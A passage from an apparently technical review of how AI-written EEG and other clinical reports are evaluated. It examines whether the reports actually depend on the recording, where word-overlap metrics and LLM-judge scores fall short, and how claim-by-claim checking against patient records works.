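This explanation is an inference, since Pradeepkumar and colleagues do not discuss failed outputs in connection with the test, and the score distributions in their appendix are for ordinary report generation, not for the altered recordings. Noise might well confuse the model, but the explanation does not show why another patient's EEG would. That EEG is a normal input, and CELM seldom seems to fail when it receives the same recordings with their own reports. The failures may come from the way the test combined recordings and prompts.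 Selection could also matter, since the remaining outputs may belong to patients with unusually standard reports. The developers have released their code, so a team with access to the hospital data and the trained model could rerun the test and count the failures.

The pattern across the five alterations is odd even without this calculation. Shuffling whole epochs leaves every ten-second stretch intact. A neurologist who read the pages in the wrong order could not follow drowsiness or a long seizure over time, but would still find the same alpha rhythm, temporal slowing and sharp waves, so most of a grounded report should stay the same. Yet shuffling reduced CELM's performance as much as noise did, and more than repeating a single epoch, which removes nearly all the information in the recording. These results are more consistent with a model that breaks down on unfamiliar input than with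 one that relies on the details of the signal.

A smaller check gives better evidence that the reports depend on the recording. The team inspected 30 reports by hand and found that CELM named the correct side of the head more often than the baselines did. A fixed template cannot tell which side is correct for each patient, but the patient's history sometimes indicates it, for example by mentioning a stroke in one hemisphere. The check would therefore be more convincing on reports written from EEG alone.

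The missing control is the same model trained without EEG. Developers could replace the EEG vectors with an equal number of learned vectors that are identical for every patient, then train on the same histories and reports. If that model scored 0.60, the recording would account for only about 0.04 of CELM's ROUGE-1, whereas a score of 0.35 would attribute most of the gain to the recording. Unlike a model given noise only at test time, this control would be tested with the same vectors it was trained with.

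Evaluators could also alter the recording in ways that should change the report predictably. If they swapped the left and right electrodes, the EEG would still be plausible, and a grounded draft should report the woman's sharp waves on the right instead of the left, with the same 9.5 Hz rhythm. Scoring each finding separately would show which ones depend on the signal, which an average over all the words in the report cannot show.

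### Text copied from other patients

Zhu and colleagues ran a control that CELM's developers did not. Their retrieval system, IED-RAG, prompts a language model to copy one of the three best-matching archived texts word for word. To learn how much the similarity mattered, they replaced the retrieved texts with random ones, drawn in one version from the whole archive and in the other from segments in the same predicted class (with or without epileptiform discharges).

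The results, in BLEU (a measure of shared word sequences, given here as a percentage), were as follows:

| Source of the copied text | Children in Wuhan | Public Temple University data |
|---|---|---|
| Any random segment | 46.3 | 50.2 |
| Random segment of the predicted class | 73.6 | 61.8 |
| Most similar segments | 89.6 | 64.1 |

On the public data, a random text from the right class scored only 2.3 points less than the retrieved one. Nearly all of the advantage over chance came from a single yes-or-no decision about discharges, which the system made with a balanced accuracy of 71.4%. The reference texts were templates that a program had filled in from the event labels. A version trained without the text descriptions had a lower balanced accuracy, 68.8%, but a slightly higher BLEU score. Zhu and colleagues attribute the higher BLEU score to generic normal texts, which overlap with many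 references.

The larger difference on the Wuhan data is harder to interpret because the archive and the test set include the same children. The dataset lists one main location and one main description for each child, so a system that recognized the child from the background rhythm would often copy the right text without identifying the discharge.

The team presents the retrieved cases as evidence that makes each report traceable. A neurologist can open the archived segment, compare the waveforms and read the original description, but these come from a different patient, so this does not meet the definition of traceability used here. The copied text may also describe things that the new segment could not show. For example, one of the Wuhan descriptions mentions sleep-activated spikes, but five seconds of EEG cannot show that spikes become more frequent in sleep, because that requires a comparison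 with the waking recording.

Even the retrieval scores make the system look better than it is. On the public data, at least one of the three retrieved segments had the correct class 85.7% of the time, which the team describes as a high probability. But the two classes were equally common in the test set, and three random picks from an equally balanced archive would include the correct class 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³). The share of individual retrieved segments with the correct class, about 66%, is more informative. It is better than chance, but about one in three segments still comes from the wrong class.

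### Following a finding back to a tool

ERIA lets readers trace a report back to the patient's recording. Each tool call specifies an interval and sometimes channels, and the session record includes its result, so readers can check what information the model had when it wrote a sentence. The tools also report their repairs to the data, such as filling in a few missing samples in a channel. If the electrode Oz is absent, the sleep tool substitutes the average of its two neighbors and reports the substitution.

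How much a reader can check depends on what each tool returns. The table applies Sameh and colleagues' published list of outputs to statements from the invented report.

| Statement | Output that bears on it | What the output leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior rhythm 9.5 Hz | Dominant rhythm in one channel over 10 to 60 seconds | Whether the patient was awake with closed eyes, which needs the sleep tool |
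| Symmetric | Correlation between matching left and right electrodes | Differences in amplitude, because two signals can correlate perfectly when one is half the size |
| Intermittent slowing, left temporal | Probability of slowing in ten-second windows | Side and region |
| Five sharp waves, left anterior temporal | Probability of a discharge, with candidate intervals | Side and region, and possibly the number |
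| Symmetric sleep spindles | None | Everything |
| No seizures | Probability of seizure-like activity, with candidate intervals | Any part of the recording that the model did not scan |

The most important missing information is which side of the head a sharp wave came from. The discharge tool indicates when a sharp wave may have occurred but not where. To write "left anterior temporal", the language model has to infer the location from other measurements, such as the amplitude in individual channels. A reviewer who traces the statement to its source could therefore find good evidence of a sharp wave but no evidence that it was on the left.

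A tool's output can also be wrong. In the developers' own tests on public data, the tool that labels a background normal or abnormal was correct 84.4% of the time, the screen for slowing and seizure-like activity 67.5%, and the finer event classifier 71.0%. The sleep tool performed worst on drowsiness, which matters because slow waves that are normal in a drowsy patient can be abnormal in an alert one. Sameh and colleagues treat these outputs as supporting evidence, not diagnoses. A traceable statement helps the neurologist find the relevant part of the recording, but the neurologist still has to look at the waveform.

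Some entries in the record come from sources other than the patient's recording. ERIA can look up passages in a small library on EEG interpretation, and it did so about twice per case. It can also store notes about a patient and clinicians' preferences for later sessions, although the developers turned this storage off for their evaluations. A sentence could be based on a general passage or an old note, so a reader would have to check its source.

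When a system uses tools to analyze the recording, its report is likely to depend on that recording, but tool use does not prove it. If the recording changes, the measurements change, but the language model may still write what it usually writes. After the team optimized ERIA's instructions, the share of cases in which it checked sleep and wakefulness in the early, middle and late parts of the recording rose from 40% to 98%. Its average agreement score on unseen test cases rose from 0.51 to 0.60. The developers take this as a sign that ERIA improved its analysis and not only its phrasing. But the optimization used clinicians' reports as feedback, so the new instructions could also have made ERIA better at producing what those clinicians usually write. Giving the tools another patient's file would help to distinguish between these explanations, but Sameh and colleagues did not report such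 a test.

### Numbers locked into the text

A language model given a correct measurement can still write a different number. In *Bridging the Compression-Precision Paradox*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) describe a system meant to prevent this. Conventional programs first calculate the values from the signal. The dominant frequency is the peak of the power spectrum, and an event's duration runs from when the signal crosses one threshold to when it falls below another. Other formulas give the amplitude and the side. The software puts each value into a fixed slot with a note of the method, interval and settings that produced it. A language model then writes the sentences around the slots, and the software lets it copy numbers but not generate new ones.

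This grounds the numbers in both ways, because they change with the signal and a reader can trace each one to a calculation. The wording around a number lacks this grounding. A model could copy "7 Hz" correctly and still describe the rhythm as normal for an alert adult.

Zhang and colleagues also claim to guarantee the accuracy of the measurements, but their results do not support this. The average frequency error was 0.18 Hz, nearly twice their clinical tolerance of 0.1 Hz, though they describe it as within that tolerance. Their system identified the correct side in a little over 85% of cases, so in the rest it could lock the wrong side into the report. They tested seizure detection and the accuracy of the values, but did not compare finished reports with clinicians' reports.

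They argue mathematically that end-to-end systems cannot preserve such measurements. There are far more possible recordings than possible compressed versions, so some recordings must share a compressed version. This is correct, but it does not imply that recordings with clearly different frequencies must share one. A network could use one of its 512 output values to preserve the dominant frequency for every patient. CELM condenses the 44,000 values in ten seconds of EEG to 200, which makes a loss of detail plausible, but only an experiment can show which details it loses.

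Locking a number also preserves any mistake made before the lock, such as the millivolts in Tung and colleagues' printed example. The system Zhang and colleagues describe rejects some impossible values, such as negative amplitudes, and a similar rule for the plausible range of scalp EEG would have caught that mistake.

Tung and colleagues used a vote among LLM judges, which can catch a sentence that departs from the list of results. But the judges had no access to the waveform, so they could not have detected errors in the list itself. Adding more judges would not help, because they would all compare the report with the same list.

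Another safeguard is to restrict which statements a system may make. For example, a portable device with seven electrodes leaves large parts of the scalp uncovered, so a report based on it should not exclude discharges over those regions. A report should also be limited to what the system's software tools can do. Because of ERIA's unsupported instruction about sleep spindles, Sameh and colleagues proposed that future versions automatically compare new instructions with a machine-readable description of what each tool can do. A similar check on the finished draft could remove the sentence about spindles or mark it as unsupported.

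### When the reason goes but the diagnosis stays

Removing unsupported statements does not necessarily correct the conclusion. The clearest demonstration comes from electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. In *RAG-TRACE*, Irankhah, Salehzehi and Hosseini (2026) had language models write reports for 1,083 patients, using published measurements and the output of a diagnostic classifier. For some reports, the models also received three cards from a library of 47 diagnostic criteria, chosen by a program that matched keywords to the likely diagnoses.

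Only 14 of the cards contained a criterion that the program could check against the patient's measurements, such as a heart rate of at least 100 beats per minute. The other 33 covered topics such as paper speed, potassium levels and troponin blood tests. The researchers deliberately built the library this way, so their error rates are weak evidence of how often a hospital's system would fail.

With the cards, 46.8% of GPT-4.1-mini's reports applied at least one criterion that the measurements contradicted or could not test. Irankhah and colleagues then used a fixed rule to withdraw all 647 such applications, of which 639 had no numerical check and eight failed one. Results from a second measurement program, which the rule did not use, supported seven of those eight withdrawals. The rule also kept 268 of the 269 original applications that the second program's results supported.

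The rule worked as the researchers designed it to, but it did not change the diagnoses. The share of reports naming a type of heart abnormality absent from the expert labels was 10.1% both before and after the withdrawal. This is probably an underestimate, because the program that searched for diagnoses missed 846 of 1,360 diagnostic sentences. With a broader search, the share was 23.0%.

Many diagnoses also lost their stated reasons. The average number of applied criteria per report fell from 0.89 before the withdrawal to 0.29 afterward, so at least seven in ten reports had no verified criterion left. Some of those patients had normal hearts, so their reports needed no criterion. For the others, the reader would see a diagnosis without the faulty argument that might have made them doubt it.

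Irankhah and colleagues compared 204 of the retained applications of criteria with the codes that cardiologists had assigned, and found the corresponding code in only 27.5%. A measurement can pass a threshold without the patient having the disease, or without the cardiologist considering the finding worth stating. The researchers therefore treat support from measurements and the correctness of a diagnosis as separate questions. In smaller checks on EEG and sleep recordings, their rule again removed errors in applying criteria but not unrelated errors.

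The same thing could happen in an EEG report. Suppose a draft for a healthy patient describes left temporal sharp waves and gives the impression "Abnormal EEG, consistent with focal epilepsy". A program finds no sharp wave at the stated time and deletes the description. Unless it also flags the impression, the referring doctor will still read that the patient may have epilepsy.

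## Scoring a generated report against the clinician's report

Developers usually use a single number to summarize how well a generated report agrees with the clinician's. The simplest method counts the words the two texts share. Other methods extract the findings from both texts and compare them, and some developers have an LLM judge grade the draft topic by topic. The choice matters because the same error can barely lower a draft's score on one measure and cut it by nearly half on another.

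### Shared words

ROUGE-1 compares the words of two texts and ignores their order. Precision is the share of the draft's words that also occur in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that also occur in the draft. The usual score, F1, combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference has the 11-word sentence "The recording shows no epileptiform discharges during wakefulness, drowsiness or sleep". A draft that leaves out only "no" has ten words, and all ten match. Precision is 1, recall is 10/11 and F1 is 0.95, although the draft reports the opposite finding.

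METEOR also accepts words with the same stem and words that a dictionary lists as synonyms. It gives recall nine times the weight of precision, and it lowers the score when the matching words are scattered. In its original form:

F = 10 × precision × recall / (recall + 9 × precision)

penalty = 0.5 × (unbroken runs of matching words / matching words)³

METEOR = F × (1 − penalty)

The table applies both formulas to invented sentences.

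| Reference | Draft | ROUGE-1 | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recording shows no epileptiform discharges during wakefulness, drowsiness or sleep. | The same sentence without "no" | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Sharp waves appear over the left anterior temporal region during drowsiness. | The same sentence with "right" for "left" | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| The recording shows no epileptiform discharges during wakefulness, drowsiness or sleep. | Awake and asleep, the patient had no spikes or sharp waves. | 0.27 | 0.14 |

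The last draft is the only correct one, and it scores far lower than the others because it shares just "the", "no" and "or" with the reference. In a whole report, the dangerous errors lower the score even less. Replacing one "left" with "right" in a 150-word report would lower its ROUGE-1 by less than 0.01.

BERTScore was designed to recognize paraphrases. A language model turns each word, or piece of a word, into a vector that depends on the words around it. For each word of the reference, the program finds the most similar vector in the draft, then averages the similarities to get recall. It does the same in the other direction for precision and combines the two as F1. A correct paraphrase should do better on this measure, but the measure is unlikely to catch a draft that names the wrong side, because "left" and "right" appear in the same kinds of sentences and so tend to have similar vectors.

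BERTScores also tend to fall within a narrow range. In the tests by Pradeepkumar and colleagues, Qwen3-4B scored within 0.1 of CELM without receiving any EEG. The range depends on the language model behind the measure and on whether the developers rescale the results, so BERTScores from different papers are hard to compare.

The three measures can rank systems differently. Pradeepkumar and colleagues gave the language model Qwen3-4B a list of signal power in five frequency bands and describe a modest gain on the Brigham reports, citing a rise in METEOR from 0.162 to 0.202. In the same table, ROUGE-1 fell from 0.269 to 0.264 and BERTScore from 0.787 to 0.770. The extra data may have led the model to write more, which would tend to raise METEOR because it rewards covering the reference and hardly penalizes extra words.

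A second disagreement concerns a version of CELM that compresses every recording to the same number of vectors to save memory. On the Massachusetts General reports, it scored 0.384 on ROUGE-1, well above the 0.304 for Qwen3-4B without any EEG. But its BERTScore was slightly lower, at 0.795 compared with 0.798.

Pradeepkumar and colleagues acknowledge that word-overlap measures do not assess clinical correctness, so they also inspected 30 reports by hand. In those reports, the baseline that received band power described the frequencies in the recording better than the baseline with a single linear layer, even though the linear-layer baseline had scored higher on ROUGE-1 at both hospitals. The sample is small, but the result is what one would expect if ROUGE-1 scores depend mainly on phrasing.

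Measures of this kind are still easy to run and repeat, and a sudden drop in scores can alert developers to empty or malformed outputs, but they cannot show that a system's reports are accurate.

### Matching facts by rule

A program can instead search both texts for particular facts and calculate precision and recall from those facts rather than from words. Wang and colleagues call their version Fact-F1 and use it to test NeuroNarrator, the model that describes ten-second segments. Their paper does not list the rules for Fact-F1, but it cites HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark that scores sets of supporting facts in a similar way.

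The invented draft for the 34-year-old woman shows how such a score works. Suppose the rules find seven facts in the clinician's report: a 9.5 Hz rhythm, symmetry, sharp waves, their location on the left, left temporal slowing, no seizures and an abnormal classification. The draft has the correct rhythm, symmetry, sharp waves, absence of seizures and classification, but it puts the sharp waves on the right, omits the slowing and adds hippocampal scarring. The draft and the clinician's report each contain seven facts and share five, so Fact-F1 is 5/7, or 0.71.

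Naming the wrong side now lowers the score as much as any other factual error, which is a clear improvement on counting words. But the score depends on which facts the developers listed. If they wrote no rule for hippocampal scarring, the program would find only six facts in the draft and the score would rise to 0.77. Rules work best for errors that the developers expected, and they can miss invented findings because these often aren't on the list.

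NeuroNarrator's average Fact-F1 was 0.703, close to the score of this faulty draft. Its BERTScore was 0.731, and its ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed, was 0.379. A Fact-F1 of 0.70 means that a substantial share of the facts did not match, and a match shows agreement with GPT-4.1's reference text, not with the signal. Wang and colleagues' interpretation of the score as confirmation that the model minimizes hallucinations and stays faithful to the signal is therefore too strong.

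The paper also reports a more direct test of the clinical content. The team used fixed rules to extract the event or condition named in each generated text, then compared it with the dataset's label. The table gives the results for four of the datasets. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy for each class, so random guessing scores 50% with two classes and 20% with five.

| Dataset and label | Fact-F1 | Balanced accuracy of the label | Guessing |
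|---|---|---|---|
| TUEV, six types of EEG event | 0.694 | 19.2% | 16.7% |
| TUSL, slowing, seizure or background | 0.653 | 31.5% | 33.3% |
| TUAB, normal or abnormal | 0.736 | 70.8% | 50% |
| HMC, five sleep stages | 0.757 | 75.0% | 20% |

The TUEV labels include epileptiform discharges, and the generated texts identified the type of event barely more often than chance. Their Fact-F1 was still close to the average for all 16 datasets. This is most likely because most of the matching facts concern frequency bands and regions of high power, which take up much of each reference text. A Fact-F1 of 0.694 alone therefore doesn't show that the model largely failed to distinguish discharges from eye movements.

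Wang and colleagues object that labels are only one part of a richer description, and that the classifiers they compare with NeuroNarrator were trained separately for each dataset. The objection is reasonable when the question is whether NeuroNarrator beats those classifiers, but it does not explain a result near chance. The extraction rules may have missed some correctly named events, though the same approach worked well enough on sleep stages.

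### ERIA's seven domains

Sameh and colleagues had an LLM judge compare each ERIA draft with the epileptologist's report in seven clinical domains. The judge receives only the two texts. It gives each domain 0 if the draft is incorrect, 1 if it is partially correct and 2 if it is clinically equivalent to the reference. It gives NA, for "not applicable", if the reference does not allow an assessment. A program then halves the marks, so that they become 0, 0.5 and 1, and calculates a weighted average:

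S = sum of (weight × score) / sum of weights

Both sums leave out the NA domains. The developers fixed the weights in advance and gave the largest weights to background activity and to findings during and between seizures.

Suppose a clinician reports a normal posterior rhythm with left temporal sharp waves and slowing, classifies the EEG as abnormal, and mentions neither seizures nor sleep. The draft describes the rhythm correctly, finds no sharp waves or slowing, calls the EEG "borderline" and adds that focal epilepsy remains possible. A judge could score it like this:

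| Domain | Weight | Score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Ictal activity (seizures) | 0.20 | NA | – |
| Interictal epileptiform activity (discharges) | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Overall classification | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| State and sleep | 0.10 | NA | – |
| Focal or regional abnormality | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Impression | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Total of assessable domains | 0.70 | | 0.35 |

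The score is 0.35/0.70 = 0.5. ERIA averaged 0.505 on the test cases before the developers improved its instructions, so a draft with this serious an omission would have scored about average. The typical ERIA draft did not necessarily miss the discharges, because many combinations of marks produce the same score.

The rubric is still much better than word overlap at detecting important errors. A report that misses a discharge can lose marks for discharges, focal abnormality, classification and impression, which together carry 0.45 of the full weight, whereas leaving out the word "no" lowered the ROUGE-1 score by 0.05.

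### What the same score can hide

A draft gets 0 for epileptiform activity if it omits sharp waves that the clinician reported, or if it reports sharp waves in a normal recording. The omission could delay treatment for epilepsy, while the false finding could lead to a diagnosis and medication that the patient does not need. A hospital choosing between two systems would want to know which error each one makes, but the average score does not distinguish them. The judge also writes comments on each domain, so the developers could use these to count the two kinds of error separately without changing the rubric.

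An invented finding can also leave the score unchanged. In the worked example, the draft could have added "two brief seizures from the left temporal region". Because the clinician did not mention seizures, the ictal domain would remain NA and the score could still be 0.5. It would fall only if the draft repeated the seizures in its impression and the judge deducted marks there. Sameh and colleagues exclude NA domains so that a brief reference does not lower a system's score. That is fair to a system that correctly describes something the clinician left out, but it also protects one that invents a finding.

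Excluding domains also makes the score depend on how much the clinician wrote. If the reference in the example had included the routine sentence "No seizures" and the draft had agreed, the ictal domain would have added 0.20 to both sums. The score would have risen by 0.11 to 0.61 (0.55/0.90), even though the draft contained the same errors. This effect could make a system look better at a hospital whose clinicians write fuller reports, but it does not distort a comparison of two systems on the same references.

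Normal findings also carry considerable weight. Suppose a program wrote the same normal report for every patient, including the 34-year-old woman in the invented example. The report would miss her sharp waves and slowing and get 0 for discharges, focal abnormality, classification and impression. It could get full marks for background, seizures and sleep, provided the judge counted the slowing only as a focal finding, for a total of 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.55. One case cannot be compared directly with an average over 100, but the example shows why a stock normal report would be a useful baseline. Sameh and colleagues do not include one, so it is unclear how much of ERIA's score reflects the analysis of abnormal recordings.

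A rubric can treat inventions separately. Zhang, Monsoor and colleagues (2026), in *Seizure-Semiology-Suite (S3)*, present a score for reports of what patients do during seizures, written from video and not from EEG:

RQI = (0.15S + 0.35C + 0.25L + 0.25T) × penalties

S is the share of expected sections present, C is the share of the reference's symptoms that the draft covers, L is agreement on left and right, and T is agreement on the order of events. The penalties for invented symptoms, irrelevant content, excessive length and hazardous statements are multipliers, so an invented symptom anywhere in the draft reduces the whole score.

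Even this score can fall only slightly when the draft gets a side wrong. L is the proportion of four features for which the draft and the reference have the same label ("left", "right" or "none"). If only one feature has a side and the draft gets it wrong, the other three still match as "none", so L falls from 1 to 0.75 and the total falls by 0.0625 before any penalty. The same mistake lowered the ROUGE-1 score of the 11-word sentence by more. To make a wrong side decisive, the developers would have to calculate L only from features that have a side, or treat a reversal as hazardous.

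### A judge that guides the system and then measures it

Sameh and colleagues divided 200 routine EEGs and their reports into 50 cases for improving ERIA's instructions, 50 for choosing among the improved versions and 100 for the final test. The average score rose from 0.510 to 0.628 on the cases used for choosing and from 0.505 to 0.602 on the test cases. The gain was somewhat smaller on the test cases, as expected when developers choose the version that scores best on a different set.

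GPT-OSS-120b judged the reports during both optimization and testing. During optimization, ERIA wrote reports for three cases at a time, and the judge scored them and commented on the mistakes. A second language model read the comments, the generated and clinicians' reports, and the record of ERIA's tool calls, then proposed new instructions. If these scored better, the team tried them on the 50 selection cases. Finally, the judge scored ERIA's reports on the 100 test cases, which neither ERIA's optimizer nor the second model had seen.

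The improvement also appeared in test cases kept separate from optimization, but this does not show that a neurologist would see it. If the judge gave partial credit for vague impressions, for example, the process would favor instructions that produce them, and test scores would rise too because the same judge assigned them. Sameh and colleagues call the score "physician-aligned" because the references are physicians' reports. They cite research in which the same model reviewed internal-medicine reports, but they do not compare its EEG scores with those of epileptologists, and they accept that EEG specialists still need to review the drafts.

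Tests scored in other ways provide some independent evidence, most of it weak. On multiple-choice questions about short EEG segments, ERIA's accuracy was 71.1% both before and after optimization. Its ROUGE-1 for descriptions of the same segments fell slightly, from 30.7% to 30.2%. Its score for answers to open questions, given by a different LLM judge (GPT-5), rose from 3.60 to 3.87. On a broader set of signal-analysis tasks, its score rose from 85.9 to 86.9 out of 100.

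These tests may understate the benefit, because the optimized instructions mainly led ERIA to examine more of the recording and pay more attention to sleep, and it can do neither with a ten-second segment. The most useful addition would be for blinded epileptologists to score the 100 pairs of drafts from before and after optimization. If they also found a gain of about 0.10, the concern about the judge would largely disappear. Scores for each domain would also help, since the published average does not show whether ERIA got better at finding discharges or at describing normal sleep.

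### Whether an LLM judge agrees with people

Wang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to score NeuroNarrator's texts from 0 to 5. A text earns one point for each of five items:

- the clinical event or condition
- the region where the signal is strongest
- the dominant frequency band
- the main change over time
- notable changes in the other bands

A text that describes the power correctly but misses a seizure can therefore score four out of five. GPT-4.1 also wrote the reference texts. If it misdescribed a measurement in the reference and NeuroNarrator had learned the same mistake, the judge would probably count the two texts as agreeing. Using another company's model as the judge would not solve this unless that model also received the original measurements.

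To check the judge, the team had human experts score 1,500 of the generated texts. The experts' scores had a distribution close to GPT-4.1's, and Wang and colleagues present this as validation of GPT-4.1 as a substitute for clinical judgment. The comparison suggests that GPT-4.1 was neither much stricter nor much more lenient than the experts overall, but it doesn't show whether they agreed on individual texts. If the experts gave 5 points to 750 texts and 3 points to the other 750, and GPT-4.1 did the reverse, the two distributions would be identical even though no text got the same score from both. Since the team had both scores for the same texts, it could have calculated how often they matched, or a kappa.

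*MedCaseAgent* (2026), a paper from outside neurology, describes a system that writes case reports on rare diseases. It compares clinicians' scores with an LLM judge's on 30 assessments of the same outputs. The two scores were within two points of each other in 23 of the 30 pairs for factuality, 24 for clinical coherence, 26 for omissions and 24 for citation accuracy.

Agreement within two points is less impressive on a short scale, because it happens more often by chance. Two people who chose numbers from 1 to 5 at random would be within two points of each other 76% of the time, or in about 23 of 30 pairs. On a scale from 1 to 10, they would be that close 44% of the time. Statistics that correct for chance, such as a weighted kappa, avoid this problem. The seven pairs with a larger gap on factuality are also a reason to keep clinicians involved, since a judge that is reliable on average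 can be badly wrong about one report.

Pradeepkumar and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B as the judge and ran it on their own computers, because the data-use agreement for the hospital reports did not allow them to send text to commercial models. The judge rated CELM above the baselines on all three criteria. CELM's text comes from a smaller Qwen model, so the judge might favor its phrasing, although some of the baselines used the same smaller model.

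### When the judge changes

A commercial judge can also change after the developers publish their results. Gu, Luo and colleagues (*CerebraGloss*, 2026) trained a model to interpret images of EEG traces and released a benchmark, CerebraGloss-Bench, to test it. The benchmark has 90 ten-second segments with multiple-choice questions, expert descriptions and open questions. A program marks the multiple-choice answers, ROUGE-1 compares the model's descriptions with the experts', and GPT-5 scores the answers to the open questions against an expert's. GPT-5 scores them from 1 to 10, according to PaperNotes' online summary of the paper.

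CerebraGloss originally scored 4.76 on the open questions, compared with 4.58 for GPT-5, which was judging its own answers. When Sameh and colleagues rescored the same released CerebraGloss answers with the current version of the benchmark's procedure, the score was 4.13. The benchmark's code requests GPT-5 without specifying a fixed version, so the company that runs the model can replace it at any time. Ordinary variation between runs could also account for some of the difference, and repeating the scoring a few times would show how much the scores vary.

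CerebraGloss's score dropped by 0.63, which is three and a half times its original lead over GPT-5. The optimized ERIA scored 3.87, which is 0.89 below CerebraGloss's published score of 4.76 but only 0.26 below its new one. Sameh and colleagues were right to use the new score for the comparison, because it came from the same judge as ERIA's.

Evaluators can limit this problem by specifying an exact version of the judge, keeping every system's answers and rescoring them all whenever the judge changes. This is easier with a judge that runs on the evaluators' own computers, because nobody else can update it. ERIA and CELM both use such a judge. A fixed judge will still repeat its errors, so its scores can be stable but inaccurate.

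Another approach is to give the judge less to decide. In the BrainBench benchmark, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a language model to extract the requested values from a free-text analysis without assessing whether they are correct. The model must leave a field empty if the text does not contain the value. A program then checks whether each extracted value is within a set tolerance of the value that a fixed script calculated from the same recording. An LLM judge assesses only conclusions that the program cannot check this way.

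The same division would suit part of an EEG report. A script could check the frequency of the posterior rhythm or the difference in amplitude between the two sides, and four of the five items that GPT-4.1 judged for NeuroNarrator are calculations of this kind. Scripts are less help with the findings that matter most to the referring doctor, because no simple formula determines whether a sharp waveform is epileptiform or what belongs in the impression.

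## Checking each statement against the patient's record

Another way to evaluate a draft is to check every claim in it against the rest of the patient's record, because comparing the draft with the clinician's report cannot settle whether a statement missing from that report is true. Researchers have developed this method mostly on hospital notes from outside neurology, where the evidence is text. Much of the evidence for an EEG report is in the signal, which limits how well the method applies to EEG reports.

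### From one summary to thirty verdicts

Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, present a system that checks a summary of a hospital stay in four steps:

1. A program cuts the summary into passages of up to about 100 words, and a language model (Llama 3.1 70B) rewrites each passage as a list of claims.
2. The system splits the patient's notes in the same way. It stores the results, which the team calls facts, in a searchable database with the date and type of each note.
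3. For each claim, the system retrieves the most relevant facts, up to 50 of them. The best version searches by meaning and by shared words, then uses another model to rank the results.
4. The language model, now acting as a judge, compares the claim with the retrieved facts and returns a verdict with a reason.

The verdict is "supported" if the facts fully support the claim, "not supported" if they contradict it or support only part of it, and "not addressed" if they do not mention it.

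One example concerns a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct. VeriFact split a six-sentence summary of his hospital stay into 30 claims and marked 27 as "supported". It marked the claim that doctors had intubated him because of worsening septic shock as "not supported", since the nursing notes gave a procedure as the reason. It marked a claim about vomiting as "not addressed", because none of the retrieved facts mentioned vomiting.

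### Claims instead of sentences

The original sentence about the intubation also stated that he needed drugs to raise his blood pressure because of septic shock. A judge that sees the whole sentence has to give one verdict on both statements, even if only one is wrong. Splitting the sentence lets the judge identify which statement the record does not support.

Many sentences in clinicians' writing cannot be checked. When Chung and colleagues ran an ordinary sentence splitter on clinician-written summaries, 19.8% of the statements were neither true nor false. Most of these were fragments or had no clear subject, and some were instructions or questions. In an EEG report, "Suggest a sleep-deprived recording" would be such an instruction. When the language model rewrote the same summaries as claims, 0.4% of the statements were neither true nor false.

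Rewriting a summary as separate claims can introduce errors. One summary listed several tests, then several conditions that the tests had not shown. The model that split it into claims wrote that an ultrasound of the heart showed no infection around the eyes, which a heart ultrasound cannot detect. An evaluator who sees only the claims would blame the summary for an error introduced by the splitting.

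Models also differ in how finely they split. In *FactEHR*, Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues (2024) had four language models split 2,168 clinical notes into claims, and some produced 2.6 times as many claims per sentence as others. More claims did not mean better coverage, since the smaller open models often left out clinical details or invented them. Current models probably make fewer such mistakes, but the number of claims still affects any percentage calculated from the claims. The team checked whether the note supported each claim and whether the claims together covered each sentence of the note. The second check would reveal a finding that the splitter had left out and that would otherwise go unchecked.

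### How well VeriFact agrees with clinicians

Chung and colleagues tested VeriFact on 100 patients from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. Each patient had two summaries, one by a clinician and one by Llama 3.1 70B. The team split both into sentences and, separately, into claims, which gave 13,290 statements. Three clinicians from a group of 25 judged each statement against the patient's notes, without knowing who had written the summary. All 25 co-authored the study. The judging took 1,618 hours, or about two and a half minutes per verdict. The majority verdict became the reference label, and other physicians settled the 478 cases in which the three clinicians each gave a different verdict.

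VeriFact agreed with the reference labels on up to 92.7% of sentences, while the highest agreement between clinicians was 88.5%, measured on claims. These figures aren't directly comparable. They cover different units of text, and the clinicians were compared with one another, while VeriFact was compared with a majority vote, which is easier to match. The figures therefore don't establish Chung and colleagues' suggestion that VeriFact is better at this task than the average clinician.

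The third column below allows a closer comparison by using the published figures to estimate how often a clinician disagrees with the majority. Clinicians disagree with the majority about half as often as they disagree with each other, because when one of three clinicians dissents, two of the three pairs disagree but only one clinician is outside the majority.

| Text | Agreement between pairs of clinicians | Average clinician's agreement with the reference labels (calculated) | VeriFact's best agreement with the reference labels |
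|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-written, claims | 88.5% | about 94% | 88.8% |
| LLM-written, sentences | 84.7% | about 92% | 92.7% |
| Clinician-written, claims | 73.3% | about 86% | 64.9% |
| Clinician-written, sentences | 66.6% | about 83% | 66.8% |

In this comparison, VeriFact matches the average clinician on LLM-written sentences and does worse on everything else. The calculation favors the clinicians somewhat, because each clinician's vote helped determine the majority. Comparing VeriFact with a fourth clinician who had not voted would be fairer.

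Overall agreement is also a weak test when most statements are true. For claims in the LLM-written summaries, the clinicians agreed 88.5% of the time, and their AC1, the version of kappa mentioned earlier, was 0.88. The two figures can be this close only if about 90% or more of the verdicts were "supported". A program that marked every claim "supported" would therefore find no errors but still agree with the reference labels about as often as VeriFact did.

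*NEJM AI* published the study in December 2025. The accompanying dataset, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), now contains 13,070 statements and includes verdicts from Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek models, so other researchers can test how much the results depend on which model is the judge. The figures above are from the preprint, in which the only judge was Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model. A current model might do better.

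### When one clinician objects

Agreement was much lower on statements that at least one clinician had marked not supported, which are the ones that matter most to an evaluator. Pairs of clinicians agreed only 34.0% of the time on such claims from LLM-written summaries, and between 31.4% and 33.2% of the time on the other three kinds of statement.

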